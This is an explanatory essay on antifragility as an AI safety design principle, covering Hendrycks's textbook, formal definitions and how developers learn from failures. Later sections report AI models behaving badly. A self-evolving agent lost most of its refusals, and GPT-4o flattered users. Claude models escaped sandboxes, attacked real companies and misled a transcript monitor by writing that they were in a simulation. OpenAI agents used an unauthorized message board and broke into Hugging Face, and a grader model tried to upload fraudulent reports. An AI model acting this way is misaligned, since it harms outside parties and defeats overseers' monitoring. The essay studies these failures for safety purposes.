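# Antifragility as a design goal for AI safety systems

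## What Hendrycks's textbook means by antifragility

Antifragility is the property of improving under shocks and stress rather than just withstanding them. The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word in *Antifragile* (2012), which builds on his earlier book *The Black Swan* (2007), about rare events that have very large effects and that most people fail to foresee. Researchers in fields from molecular biology to transport planning have since taken up the idea. In AI safety, Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) lists antifragility among eight principles for designing safe systems, and the paper *Position* (2025) argues that the whole field must adopt an antifragile perspective.

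Dan Hendrycks is a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Antifragility appears as a principle in his textbook's chapter on safety engineering, and it is hard to understand without some of that field's terms.

### Risk, and four words for how systems take stress

Safety engineers study how airplanes, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems fail, and how designers can make the failures rarer or milder. They call a source of possible harm a hazard. The classic equation for the risk that a hazard poses multiplies the probability of an accident by the harm the accident would do:

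Risk = probability × severity

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a leak that would cost $10 million. The risk is then $100,000 a year. To get the total risk of the plant, an engineer adds up the figures for all its hazards. A longer version of the equation brings in the people or things in danger:

Risk = probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure to a wet floor grows with the number of people who walk across it, and vulnerability grows with the brittleness of their bones. Hendrycks uses this version to convey that lowering any one factor lowers the risk, even when nobody can quantify that risk. He does not intend it as rigorous mathematics.

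A stressor is an event that puts a system under strain, such as an attack, an error, an accident or an unfamiliar situation. A wine glass is fragile because harm grows faster than the stress does, so one fall from a table does more damage than a hundred light taps. A paving stone is robust because people can walk on it for years without making it worse or better. A foam mattress is resilient because it gives way under a sleeper and regains its shape in the morning. A new guitarist's fingertips are antifragile because half an hour a day on steel strings builds calluses that soon make an hour painless. Six hours on the first day would only cause blisters, and most antifragile things have a similar limit.

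*Preparing for Black Swans* (2024), a paper on machine learning, quotes Taleb's own, simpler contrast: "The resilient resists shocks and stays the same; the antifragile gets better." Taleb's "resilient" covers both the stone and the mattress. Engineers often distinguish the two, because a system that never stops working needs a different design from one that stops and recovers.

### The entry on antifragility

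The eight principles are redundancy (backup components), transparency (operators who understand the system), separation of duties (no single agent able to misuse the whole system), least privilege (only the access that a task requires), fail-safes (features that keep a failure harmless), antifragility, negative feedback mechanisms (processes that damp down a system if operators lose control of it) and defense in depth (several of these protections at once). Hendrycks wants designers to build them in from the start and to apply them to both the AI and the system around it, including the organization that creates the AI.

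The textbook's list defines antifragility as learning from previous failures to fail less often in future. The fuller entry also includes learning from near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. An antifragile system recovers from a failure or near miss and becomes more robust against later ones.

The textbook's definition is weaker than Taleb's. If the leak at the chemical plant happens, costs $10 million, and teaches the managers enough to cut the yearly chance of another from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the plant has learned from a failure and will fail less often, as the definition requires. But the lesson saves only $90,000 a year on average, so it would take about 111 years to repay the cost of the accident. Over any shorter period, the plant would have been better off without the leak, so it has not gained from the shock in Taleb's sense. If the managers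 had learned the same lesson from a near miss that cost $100,000, the savings would have covered that cost in just over a year. Most of the principle's value therefore seems to come from learning from small failures. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) had already made a related point about regulation in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which says that waiting for catastrophes to spur regulators can make a repeat less likely but cannot prevent the first one.

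Hendrycks first gives examples from the body. Weight-bearing exercise strains muscle and bone, which tend to grow larger and denser in response, so the body can lift more. An immune system that has fought off a pathogen tends to become stronger, which makes reinfection less likely. Groups of people can be antifragile too. After a failure, a team might examine the causes, address them and fail less often.

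These cases differ in ways that matter for machines. Stronger muscles help with almost any load, while immunity protects mainly against the pathogen that provoked it. Both responses are automatic, and evolution has shaped them to generally serve the body. A team improves only if someone examines what went wrong and diagnoses it correctly. An AI model that learns from its failures would respond automatically, as a muscle does, but it would lack the long evolutionary history that makes a muscle's response useful.

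The proposal for AI itself takes up only a few sentences. Designers would let a system keep learning while people use it. Ordinarily, a developer trains a model, fixes its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and releases it. Mistakes made after release don't change the model, so it can repeat them in the same situation. If something in its surroundings led an adaptive model to a bad decision, it could adjust and act differently in similar circumstances.

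Each step is harder than it sounds. The model needs some signal that the decision was bad. It must also connect the bad result with the right feature of the situation, or it will avoid the wrong thing. And the adjustment must not spoil behavior that was already sound. The entry names no training method that would do all this, and there were few to choose from in 2024, when *Preparing for Black Swans* described formal frameworks for antifragility in machine learning as scarce.

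Roughly half of the entry is a warning. The same adaptability that lets a model learn to avoid hazards also lets it pick up behavior that nobody anticipated or wanted, and Hendrycks expects such models to be harder to control because they keep evolving. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted 16 hours. He closes by telling designers to think carefully about whether to use adaptive AIs, and none of the other seven entries ends with a similar doubt. Tay is also the only actual AI system in the entry, since the examples of success are all bodies and teams.

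### One word for two things

The example of the team that studies its failures suggests a second meaning, which is clear in the exercises on the textbook's website. In one question under *Safe Design Principles*, investigators review a major accident at an industrial plant, and the organization changes its structure and processes to make a similar accident less likely. The student has to name the principle this illustrates, and the answer is antifragility.

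People in that plant find the cause, choose the remedy, and can reverse it if it turns out badly, so no machine has to learn anything. In an adaptive model, the change happens inside the system, possibly without anyone reviewing it. The warning about control therefore applies fully to the adaptive model but only weakly to the plant. Organizations can also learn the wrong lesson, but they usually do so more slowly and leave a record. An AI developer could be antifragile in the plant's sense while running a model that never changes in use. Staff would collect the model's failures, train a corrected version, test it and release it.

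Hendrycks's earlier publications treat these two things separately. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that models will need to "improve from novel experiences" because training cannot anticipate everything, and they cited Taleb's *Antifragile* in support. In the same paragraph, they called for work on protecting adaptive systems from poisoned data, which is data planted or corrupted to mislead a model, and cited Microsoft's statement on Tay. The proposal and the warning therefore appeared together three years before the textbook, but as a research direction rather than a design principle.

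The list of principles comes from a different source, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analyzing threats to humanity's long-term future. It names seven principles: redundancy, defense in depth, transparency, least privilege, loose coupling, separation of duties and fail-safes. Antifragility is not among them. An appendix mentions studying near misses as a habit of high reliability organizations, which operate hazardous systems and avoid catastrophe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives five sample principles, also without antifragility, and again describes studying failures and near misses as a practice of high reliability organizations.

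The textbook added antifragility and negative feedback to the 2022 list and dropped loose coupling, which means keeping a system's parts separate enough that a failure in one does not spread quickly to the rest. Loose coupling still appears as an answer in *Safe Design Principles*, for a driver who keeps a safe distance from the car in front, but this is probably a leftover. Hendrycks cites the 2022 paper for the six principles that carried over and only Taleb for antifragility.

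Hendrycks and Mazeika present seven design principles that safety-critical systems in different industries have in common. Antifragility has less of this experience behind it than the other six. High reliability organizations do learn from accidents and near misses, but the entry cites no comparable experience with machines that keep learning in service.

### Where antifragility pulls against the other principles

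Several of the other principles work by restricting a system, while an adaptive model needs freedom to change and exposure to things that go wrong. One fail-safe that Hendrycks suggests for AI would track a model's confidence in its own decisions and stop it from acting when confidence drops below a critical level. Confidence should be lowest in unfamiliar situations, which are where an adaptive model has most to learn. Least privilege might mean keeping a model off the internet and denying it high-level access to confidential information. That protects against a lot, but it also removes many of the stressors that adaptation depends on. Permission to alter its own parameters is arguably a large privilege too.

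Negative feedback conflicts with antifragility more directly. In the textbook's version, monitors watch for an AI that is gaining power or behaving hazardously, and a countermeasure follows automatically. One countermeasure is to reset the AI to a previous version, which would erase everything it had learned since then, including useful lessons. Transparency also suffers, though less obviously, because operators who understood a model at its release may not understand how it has changed six months later.

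Hendrycks does not go through these conflicts one by one, but cautions early in the chapter that some principles may be less useful, or even counterproductive, in some kinds of system. He discusses this most fully for redundancy, where backup components add complexity and several monitoring systems can give an operator contradictory instructions.

The textbook's closest thing to a worked example of antifragility appears in its discussion of defense in depth. Social distancing and the immune system are two layers of protection against a virus. But someone with very little social contact also encounters few pathogens, which could weaken their immune system. Hendrycks uses this example to show that layers of defense can interact in unexpected ways. It illustrates antifragility at least as well, since the immune system is one of the textbook's examples of an antifragile system and distancing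 deprives it of stressors. In the longer risk equation, distancing lowers exposure but may raise vulnerability, so their product could rise or fall.

The example has limits. Avoiding infection mostly leaves a person unprepared for the pathogens they did not meet, which is a smaller loss than the wasting of an unused muscle. When a virus is deadly, distancing is plainly the better choice. The trade-off is also not always necessary, since vaccination, which the textbook counts among the protective measures, trains the immune system without causing the disease.

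How serious the conflict is for AI depends on whether a designer wants the model itself to be antifragile or the organization that develops it. The textbook's classic example of a fail-safe is elevator brakes, which are held open by tension in the cables and clamp onto the rails if the cables break, stopping the cabin. The elevator is no better for the experience, but its engineers can study the near miss and change the inspection schedule before anyone dies. A fail-safe that halts an AI model could help its developer in the same way, by leaving a record of what went wrong and time to test a correction. So restrictions that deprive an adaptive model of experience can still give an organization survivable failures to learn from. The drawback is delay, because the model stays the same until people have found the fault and released a new version.

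## How to tell whether a system is antifragile

Designers who want a model or the organization around it to be antifragile need a measurement that could show that it isn't. Researchers have proposed several mathematical definitions, and a system can meet one while failing another. The oldest is based on how outcomes respond to variation. Two newer ones, from machine learning, are based on how far a learner falls short of the best available choices.

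### Gains from variation

In *Antifragility*, Taleb (2011) imagines a grandmother who spends two hours at 70°F. If she spent one hour at 0°F and the next at 140°F, the average would still be 70°F, but she might not survive. Her health is fragile to temperature because variation around the average harms her. An antifragile system would benefit from the variation.

Mathematicians call a response like the grandmother's concave and the opposite convex. With a convex response, varied doses do more good than a steady dose with the same average. Suppose a system's gain equals the dose squared. Two doses of 2 give 4 + 4 = 8. A dose of 0 and a dose of 4 have the same average but give 0 + 16 = 16.

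Suppose that any dose above 5 breaks the system. By the formula, doses of 0 and 6 should give a total of 36, compared with 18 for two doses of 3, but the 6 destroys the system. So the system is antifragile only within a range of doses. This limit matters more when doses are random. Taleb illustrates convexity with a die, whose average roll is 3.5. The square of 3.5 is 12.25, but the average of the squared rolls is about 15.17. A system that took its doses from a die would benefit from the variation until the first 6, which takes six rolls on average.

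Taleb accepts that an antifragile system benefits from stress only up to a limit. In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (2012), he argues that lifting 100 pounds once strengthens a weightlifter more than lifting 50 pounds twice, but only until the weight approaches the most the lifter can manage. *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) describes antifragility as a "local" convex response, meaning one that holds over part of the curve.

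Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, turned the idea into a definition about tails, the extreme ends of a range of outcomes. They begin with fragility. They pick a central outcome and a breaking point below it, then work out how much of any extra volatility ends up beyond the breaking point:

Fragility = change in ξ ÷ change in s⁻

Here s⁻ is the average amount by which outcomes fall short of the center, counting zero for those above it, and ξ is the part of that average that comes from outcomes beyond the breaking point. Suppose markets become more volatile and a bank's average shortfall rises by $1 million. The bank's fragility is 0.8 if $800,000 of the rise comes from losses large enough to bankrupt it, and 0.05 if only $50,000 does.

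Showing that a system is antifragile takes two measurements. One must show that fragility stays below a set limit, so that extra volatility does little harm in the bad tail. The other must show that, over a stated range of good outcomes, gains respond to volatility at least as strongly as they would if the response were linear. Trial and error passes if each error does little harm and a success can bring a large gain. A gamble with huge possible winnings and ruinous possible losses fails, even if it looks good on average.

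People rarely know the probabilities of extreme outcomes, so Taleb and Douady also suggest a shortcut, raising and lowering the stressor by the same amount and comparing the effects. In their example, a government expects 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. A one-point fall would therefore cut the deficit by 125 billion, while a one-point rise would add 350 billion, so the budget is fragile to unemployment however likely either change is. They recommend the same check for banks, some of which have passed a stress test at one level and collapsed soon afterwards. AI testers could similarly raise and lower the share of corrupted inputs that a model receives.

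The shortcut can give the wrong answer when the breaking point lies outside the tested range. In the dose-squared case, a tester who tries 3 and 5 instead of a steady 4 gets an average gain of 17 rather than 16, so the system looks antifragile even though a dose of 6 would destroy it. Taleb and Douady advise trying wider and wider variations, which works on a spreadsheet or in a simulation but is a dangerous way to find the breaking point of a system in use.

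Convexity and learning are also different properties, which matters for AI safety. Each dose leaves the dose-squared system unchanged, and a lottery ticket with an open-ended prize can gain from volatility without improving at anything. The guitarist's fingertips improve under stress, but they do better with steady doses than with varied ones. The goal in Hendrycks's textbook is for a system to fail less often after a failure, so the definition has to describe how the system changes over time.

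### Regret against a moving target

Ming Jin, a researcher at Virginia Tech, proposed such a definition in *Preparing for Black Swans*. It comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make one decision after another as data arrive. Each decision has a cost, and dynamic regret is how much worse the learner does than the best choice at each moment, added up over time:

Dynamic regret = total cost of the learner's choices − total cost of the best choice at each moment

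Suppose a navigation program picks a 30-minute route on Monday, when the best route took 25 minutes. On Tuesday the best route is a different road that takes 38 minutes, and the program picks one that takes 40. Its dynamic regret over the two days is 5 + 2 = 7 minutes.

Jin measures an environment's variability by, for example, adding up how far the best choice moves from each step to the next. A learner is antifragile if its regret is a strictly concave function of variability, so that each extra unit of variability adds less regret than the one before. If regret equals the square root of variability, raising variability from 100 to 400 raises regret from 10 to 20.

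Regret still rises with variability in this example, but less than proportionally, and the learner would do best with no variability at all. This is a weaker property than gaining from disorder, though it is related to Taleb's convexity. Periods that alternate between variability of 100 and 400 produce an average regret of 15, while a steady 250 produces 15.8. For the same average variability, the learner therefore does better when the level fluctuates than when it stays constant.

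Because its benchmark moves, dynamic regret can also fall while a system becomes less safe. For example, an AI system that runs a factory might cause 10 accidents in a calm year, when the best possible choices would have caused 5, and 52 in a turbulent year, when the best choices would have caused 50. Its regret would fall from 5 to 2 even though accidents rose more than fivefold. Anyone using dynamic regret to judge safety would therefore have to report the number of accidents as well.

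Some theorists doubt that any learner can meet Jin's definition because of lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can keep its regret below a certain level in the worst case. For example, if an opponent tosses a coin each round to decide which of two buttons is correct, no learner can expect to be right more than half the time, so regret grows by half a mistake every round on average.

Jin discusses a lower bound on regret of roughly the square root of T × V, where T is the number of steps and V is the variability. Jin's definition covers environments that never stop changing, where V grows in proportion to T. Ignoring constants, regret is then at least 100 when T and V are both 100, and at least 400 when both are 400. The bound quadruples along with variability, so the response is a straight line rather than a concave curve.

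Jin replies that these proofs rely on opponents or cost functions that have no pattern to learn. Real environments have structure that a learner can exploit. Physical systems often change smoothly, and apparent chaos may come from a few recurring hidden conditions. For instance, electricity demand might switch between weekday and holiday patterns. A learner that recognized both could respond well however often they alternated, so more switching would add little regret. Engineers can also make changes easier to predict by taking sensor readings more often.

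This answer works well for shocks that recur but much less well for unprecedented ones. Jin warns that assuming smoothness or predictability may leave surprises out of the model, and that methods relying on a limited set of hidden conditions fall short when new conditions keep appearing. A learner could therefore count as antifragile in an environment that alternates between weekdays and holidays, yet be unable to cope when a solar storm knocks out the grid.

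### Falling regret and repeated patching

Jin and Hyunin Lee proposed a simpler test in *Position*. They consider a community of developers whose model of the world improves slowly as new attacks and accidents come to light. Between updates, the developers look for the best policy under their current model. The robustness gap is the value the developers lose by using a mistaken model to choose a policy.

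Jin and Lee average these gaps over all the updates so far. A system is antifragile if the average falls over time and fragile if it rises. For example, a system with gaps of 10, 8, 6 and 4 has running averages of 10, 9, 8 and 7, so it is antifragile. Jin and Lee expect few systems to stay level for long, because new threats keep accumulating against any system that does not improve.

An ordinary learner in calm conditions also meets the definition, because the definition doesn't require stress. A program that sorts the same kind of mail in the same office will make fewer mistakes as it sees more examples, and its average regret will fall even though it has never been under stress. A running average can also hide recent trouble. With gaps of 10, 2, 2 and 4, the average goes from 10 to 6, then 4.7, then 4.5. It keeps falling even though the last gap is twice the one before.

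Measuring the gap is hard too. An exact figure requires the value of the best policy in the true environment. Developers don't know that policy, since they would otherwise be using it. *Position* calls measurement "tricky" and suggests detailed simulations, partial feedback from rare failures and statistical estimates of the uncertainty. It also lets developers compare their model with the best one they could feasibly build instead of with the true environment. But a danger that nobody has imagined would be missing from both models, so it would not add to the measured gap. Discovering a new kind of attack improves the benchmark and may worsen a team's score, so a team can keep a good score by no longer looking for new attacks.

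Repeated patching is hard to classify under any of these definitions. Users find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules, and the developer fixes it. A week later users find another, and this continues for years. The developer learns from each failure, but it is not obvious that the system is getting better at anything except resisting old jailbreaks.

*Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) gives a loose definition for machines that plan sequences of actions to reach a goal. Such a machine is antifragile to a set of hazards if it starts out fragile to them and eventually becomes robust or resilient. Designers decide whether the improvement should extend to related hazards, so a chatbot that resists only the jailbreaks its developer has already seen would qualify.

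Jin and Lee set a higher standard. They compare fixing faults one by one to "whack-a-mole" and say an antifragile system should generalize from a failure to related ones, so that new vulnerabilities appear less often. They would also like adaptation to be continuous and perhaps automatic, whereas developers usually retrain a model in separate rounds. Speed seems less important than generalization, because a slow process that prevents a whole family of faults does more for safety than a fast one that fixes them one at a time.

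The rate of new faults is a useful measure, but it can fall for several reasons. Suppose that two teams each fix 10 jailbreaks in January, and by April one is still fixing 10 a month and the other only 3. The second team's fixes may have generalized to new attacks. But its testers may simply have spent less time searching, or ordinary patching may have been using up a fixed stock of weaknesses in the chatbot. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would have to hold the search effort constant and try kinds of attack that played no part in the fixes.

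### Whether the concept adds anything

Even a good measure of antifragility might only capture something engineers already study under another name. David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, includes under "resilience" the ability to stretch when surprises exceed what designers planned for, and the ability to keep adapting over long periods. This is much broader than recovering from a shock and covers much of what Jin and Lee want from antifragility. If resilience already includes learning and adaptation, the claim that resilient systems only recover while antifragile ones improve depends on a narrow definition of resilience.

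Researchers interviewed experts about nine related concepts for *The Need to Reconcile Concepts that Characterize Systems Facing Threats* (2021) and found no consensus on how to use them. Größler (2020) developed a version of antifragility for managers and applied it to a simulated supply chain. Van Daalen's *On the meaning and operationalization of antifragility* later re-examined both the definition and Größler's way of applying it.

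The best reply comes from *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications*, in which the risk researcher Terje Aven (2015) compared Taleb's idea with the established principles of risk management and concluded that it makes an important contribution. Aven thinks it draws attention to how risk and performance change over time, and to the need for some variation, uncertainty and risk now to achieve high performance later.

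The need for some variation is the more distinctive part of antifragility. A resilience engineer can hope that a system will adapt to trouble without believing that it needs trouble. Antifragility in Aven's sense implies that a system kept away from all stress will end up worse than one that has faced some. Developers can test that claim, which may be false for many AI systems. The sceptics are still right that the word is of little practical use without such a test, because people could apply it to almost any system that improves.

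### Comparing a system with its unstressed copy

Developers can copy an AI model exactly, so they could put one copy under stress and give the other the same amount of training in ordinary conditions. Any improvement that would have happened without stress should then show up in both copies.

Next, they would expose both copies to a kind of stressor that neither had met. A model that had only memorized fixes for old attacks would do no better than its copy. Finally, they would subtract the harm done by the original stress:

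Net benefit = harm avoided on new stressors − extra harm done by the original stress

Suppose a bank has two copies of a model that detects fraud. One spends a month facing unusually inventive scammers, who cost the bank $50,000 more than the other copy loses in ordinary service. Both copies then face a new type of scam. The unstressed copy lets through $300,000 of fraud and the stressed copy lets through $180,000. The stress prevented $120,000 of losses, for a net benefit of $70,000. If the difficult month had cost an extra $150,000 instead of $50,000, the bank would be $30,000 worse off despite the model's improvement, much like the chemical plant after its leak.

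The bank should also count any ordinary performance that the stressed copy lost, for example by blocking more honest payments. It should repeat the experiment at several levels of stress. *Preparing for Black Swans* argues that watching a system through a single history cannot establish antifragility, and recommends controlled experiments with different amounts of stress. Testing at several levels would also help to locate the point at which more stress becomes harmful.

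Jin acknowledges that such experiments may be too dangerous for a hospital or a power grid, and suggests using simulations and records of past failures instead. Stress in a simulation does almost no harm, so there is little harm to subtract, but the result is only reliable if the simulation closely resembles the real system. Organizations are even harder to test, because nobody can copy a company and its staff. Researchers would have to compare similar teams that had faced different amounts of trouble, and those teams would differ in other ways too.

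Even a well-run comparison cannot include a danger that nobody has foreseen, because the testers have to think of the final stressor, which is new only to the model.

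## Learning from failure in AI models and in the organizations that run them

Most of the evidence from real AI systems comes from company post-mortems, a few laboratory studies and public lists of incidents, which is less rigorous than comparing a stressed system with an unstressed copy. This evidence suggests that a model that adapts to whatever input it receives often becomes less safe, unless people carefully choose what it learns from. AI companies make many changes after an incident, but they have rarely shown that these changes made later incidents less likely.

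### Models that adapt

Hendrycks's warning about adaptive models cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft meant to get better at conversation by talking to people on Twitter. Users fed it offensive remarks, and it began posting its own. Tay adapted to its surroundings, but it had no reliable way to detect that copying these users was a failure.

Something similar happened to GPT-4o without any attack. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, a chatbot with 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the update.

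OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of a model update's sycophancy to user feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so training can reward flattery that should count as a mistake.

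OpenAI's tests had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the required checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update. It later promised to add a sycophancy check, let behavioral problems block a launch, and give testers' impressions more weight. The post-mortem came out four days after the rollback began, too early to show whether these changes worked.

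OpenAI's staff could at least inspect GPT-4o before each update, but an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, to complete a task) may modify itself without waiting for inspection. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several such agents before and after a period of self-improvement. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and wrote itself notes on strategy, while its parameters stayed the same. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

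Another agent in the study came closer to the antifragile ideal because it learned from its own failures. It practiced using a computer by identifying steps that had recently gone wrong and training on tasks that targeted them. Afterwards it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites. The failures it learned from were unfinished tasks, and caution presumably did little to help it finish them. Models that trained on tasks they created themselves also became less safe in every case. Shao and colleagues followed two of these models through 200 training steps and found that their safety declined gradually.

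These methods aimed at performance rather than safety, so the results don't show that all adaptation is dangerous. Two experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggest that the danger depends heavily on what the training rewards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model that engineers deliberately trained in 80 environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) where cheating could raise the score. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in a later simulation based on a real break-in, a Claude model trained to cheat attacked an outside company's systems in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

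The second experiment had the opposite result. Engineers gave a half-trained copy of Claude Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits, including some impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic then scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with high scores for explaining away evidence or rules that stood in the way of a task. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version, which was trained further from the same half-trained copy without the extra practice, averaged 4.1. The copy that faced more of this particular stress ended up safer, at least in simulated scenarios. But engineers had designed the stress and decided what counted as a good response, which is very different from letting a model learn from whatever happens to it.

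### Defenses that learn from attacks

A developer can also use failures to train a filter around the model, without changing the model itself. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through and studied how well a developer could react after seeing a few. A language model generated many variations on each observed attack, and the researchers used these to train a filter that screens requests before they reach the chatbot. Given one example of each kind of attack, the best version cut the success rate of familiar kinds by a factor of more than 240 and of unfamiliar kinds by a factor of more than 15, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests.

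This is more than patching, because a small amount of harm led to protection against unfamiliar attacks as well as the original one. That makes it among the better evidence for antifragility in an AI system. However, the result comes from a benchmark. Real attackers can study a filter and change their methods, and a full estimate of the benefit would subtract the damage done by the first successful attack.

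Some researchers want to build this kind of learning into the whole system. In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sun, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose AI modeled on the immune system, "resistant" to known threats and "resilient" to unforeseen ones. An earlier version, *R²AI* (2025), describes four parts: a fast model that responds in real time, a slower one that verifies and reasons, a "safety wind tunnel" that simulates attacks, and an external environment that supplies realistic situations. The system is supposed to keep getting safer as it learns, which makes the proposal closer to antifragility than to resilience. It is still an untested proposal. The results for self-modifying agents suggest that feedback loops like these could also erode safety, which is a good reason to test such a system before deploying it.

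### Companies after an incident

When an organization learns from a failure, someone reports what happened, investigators work out why, engineers change something, and testers check whether the change helped. Taleb's example is air travel, where each crash leads to lessons that make later flights safer. The airline industry is antifragile, but the passengers on the crashed plane gain nothing. Taleb contrasts this with banking, where one collapse makes the next more likely. AI has something in common with both. Copies of a model share its faults, so a weakness discovered in one may affect all of them, but a developer can also correct them all at once.

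Airlines learn from each other's crashes as well as their own. AI companies did this at least once in 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. In response, Anthropic searched its records and found break-ins of its own.

Jin and Lee want such learning to become routine. In *Position* they suggest an AI version of CVE, the public catalog that gives each known software flaw an identifying number. They would replace fixed leaderboards with tests that grow as people discover new exploits, and they would have developers invite outside testers and repeat old checks on a schedule. They regard a claim to have passed "the" robustness test as a warning sign. They also acknowledge that publishing an exploit can help attackers, that logs of near misses can contain private data, and that smaller laboratories may not be able to afford the testing.

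A small shared record already exists. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from OpenAI. The imbalance probably reflects which companies disclose incidents more than which companies have them. Investigators also need more detail than a short public description provides. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and share them on request.

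Jin and Lee propose running stress tests in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep a failure from causing harm outside. However, the most serious incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI investigated in 2026 began in environments that were supposed to be isolated.

#### Anthropic's test incidents

Four Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's account of the cause changed as it investigated. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on July 30, treating them mostly as operational failures because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. By September it had found a fourth incident, searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and concluded that models had explained away evidence that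 their targets were real and had acted recklessly. Correcting the misconfiguration would have prevented these incidents, but it would not have changed that behavior.

Anthropic paused the tests and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to verify that a sandbox is sealed, check that each task has a solution and tell the model explicitly what it may not do. It also added scenarios like the incidents to its pre-release tests.

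The company did measure the behavior of newer models, with mixed results. In a simulation of the original kind of test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. But the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 21%, so much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing the new models with Mythos 5, which did unusually badly. The newer models improved more clearly on sandbox escapes, which Opus 4.6 attempted in 56% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

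The incidents may have contributed little even to the clearer improvements. Anthropic attributes the decline in biased reasoning to independent changes in training, since it had not been tracking the problem closely before the investigation. The newer models became safer in this respect, but that doesn't show that the company learned from its failures how to make them safer.

The investigation also exposed a weakness in one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the worst incident, because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic said it would make the monitor harder to mislead and was running an additional one in the meantime.

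#### OpenAI's missed warning

OpenAI failed to act on a near miss before its most serious incident. In late May 2026 one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. Staff closed a known security hole and rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed. By July 8 agents had regained internet access. Over the next several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19.

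OpenAI then tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It also clarified who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

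OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is a useful check that the fix addresses the original failure. But OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve detection of the behaviors involved, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect unfamiliar behaviors.

In September OpenAI introduced a process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October its public list had 19 incidents. Most had occurred in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company said it had since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and expanded its monitoring.

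Forlini reported no measured improvement from these changes, and the smaller number of incidents after June is not enough to show that they worked. Some recent incidents may not have come to light yet, and broader monitoring should uncover more of them. A fair comparison would also need the number of agent runs in each month. The latest incident on the list, from October 6, involved an AI model that was supposed to grade other models and tried to upload fraudulent reports.

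### What reporting deadlines can do

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report serious incidents, the first step in learning from them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act allows 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026).

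A deadline can stop a company from withholding a known problem, but it generally starts to run only when the company learns of the problem. OpenAI did not know about three of its June incidents until August or September, so even a 72-hour limit would not have produced a report in June. The laws also leave out many near misses, which are the least harmful failures to learn from. SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by death, injury or catastrophic harm, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Fortune reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like its agents' takeover of a German wiki.

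### Technology that changes faster than the lessons

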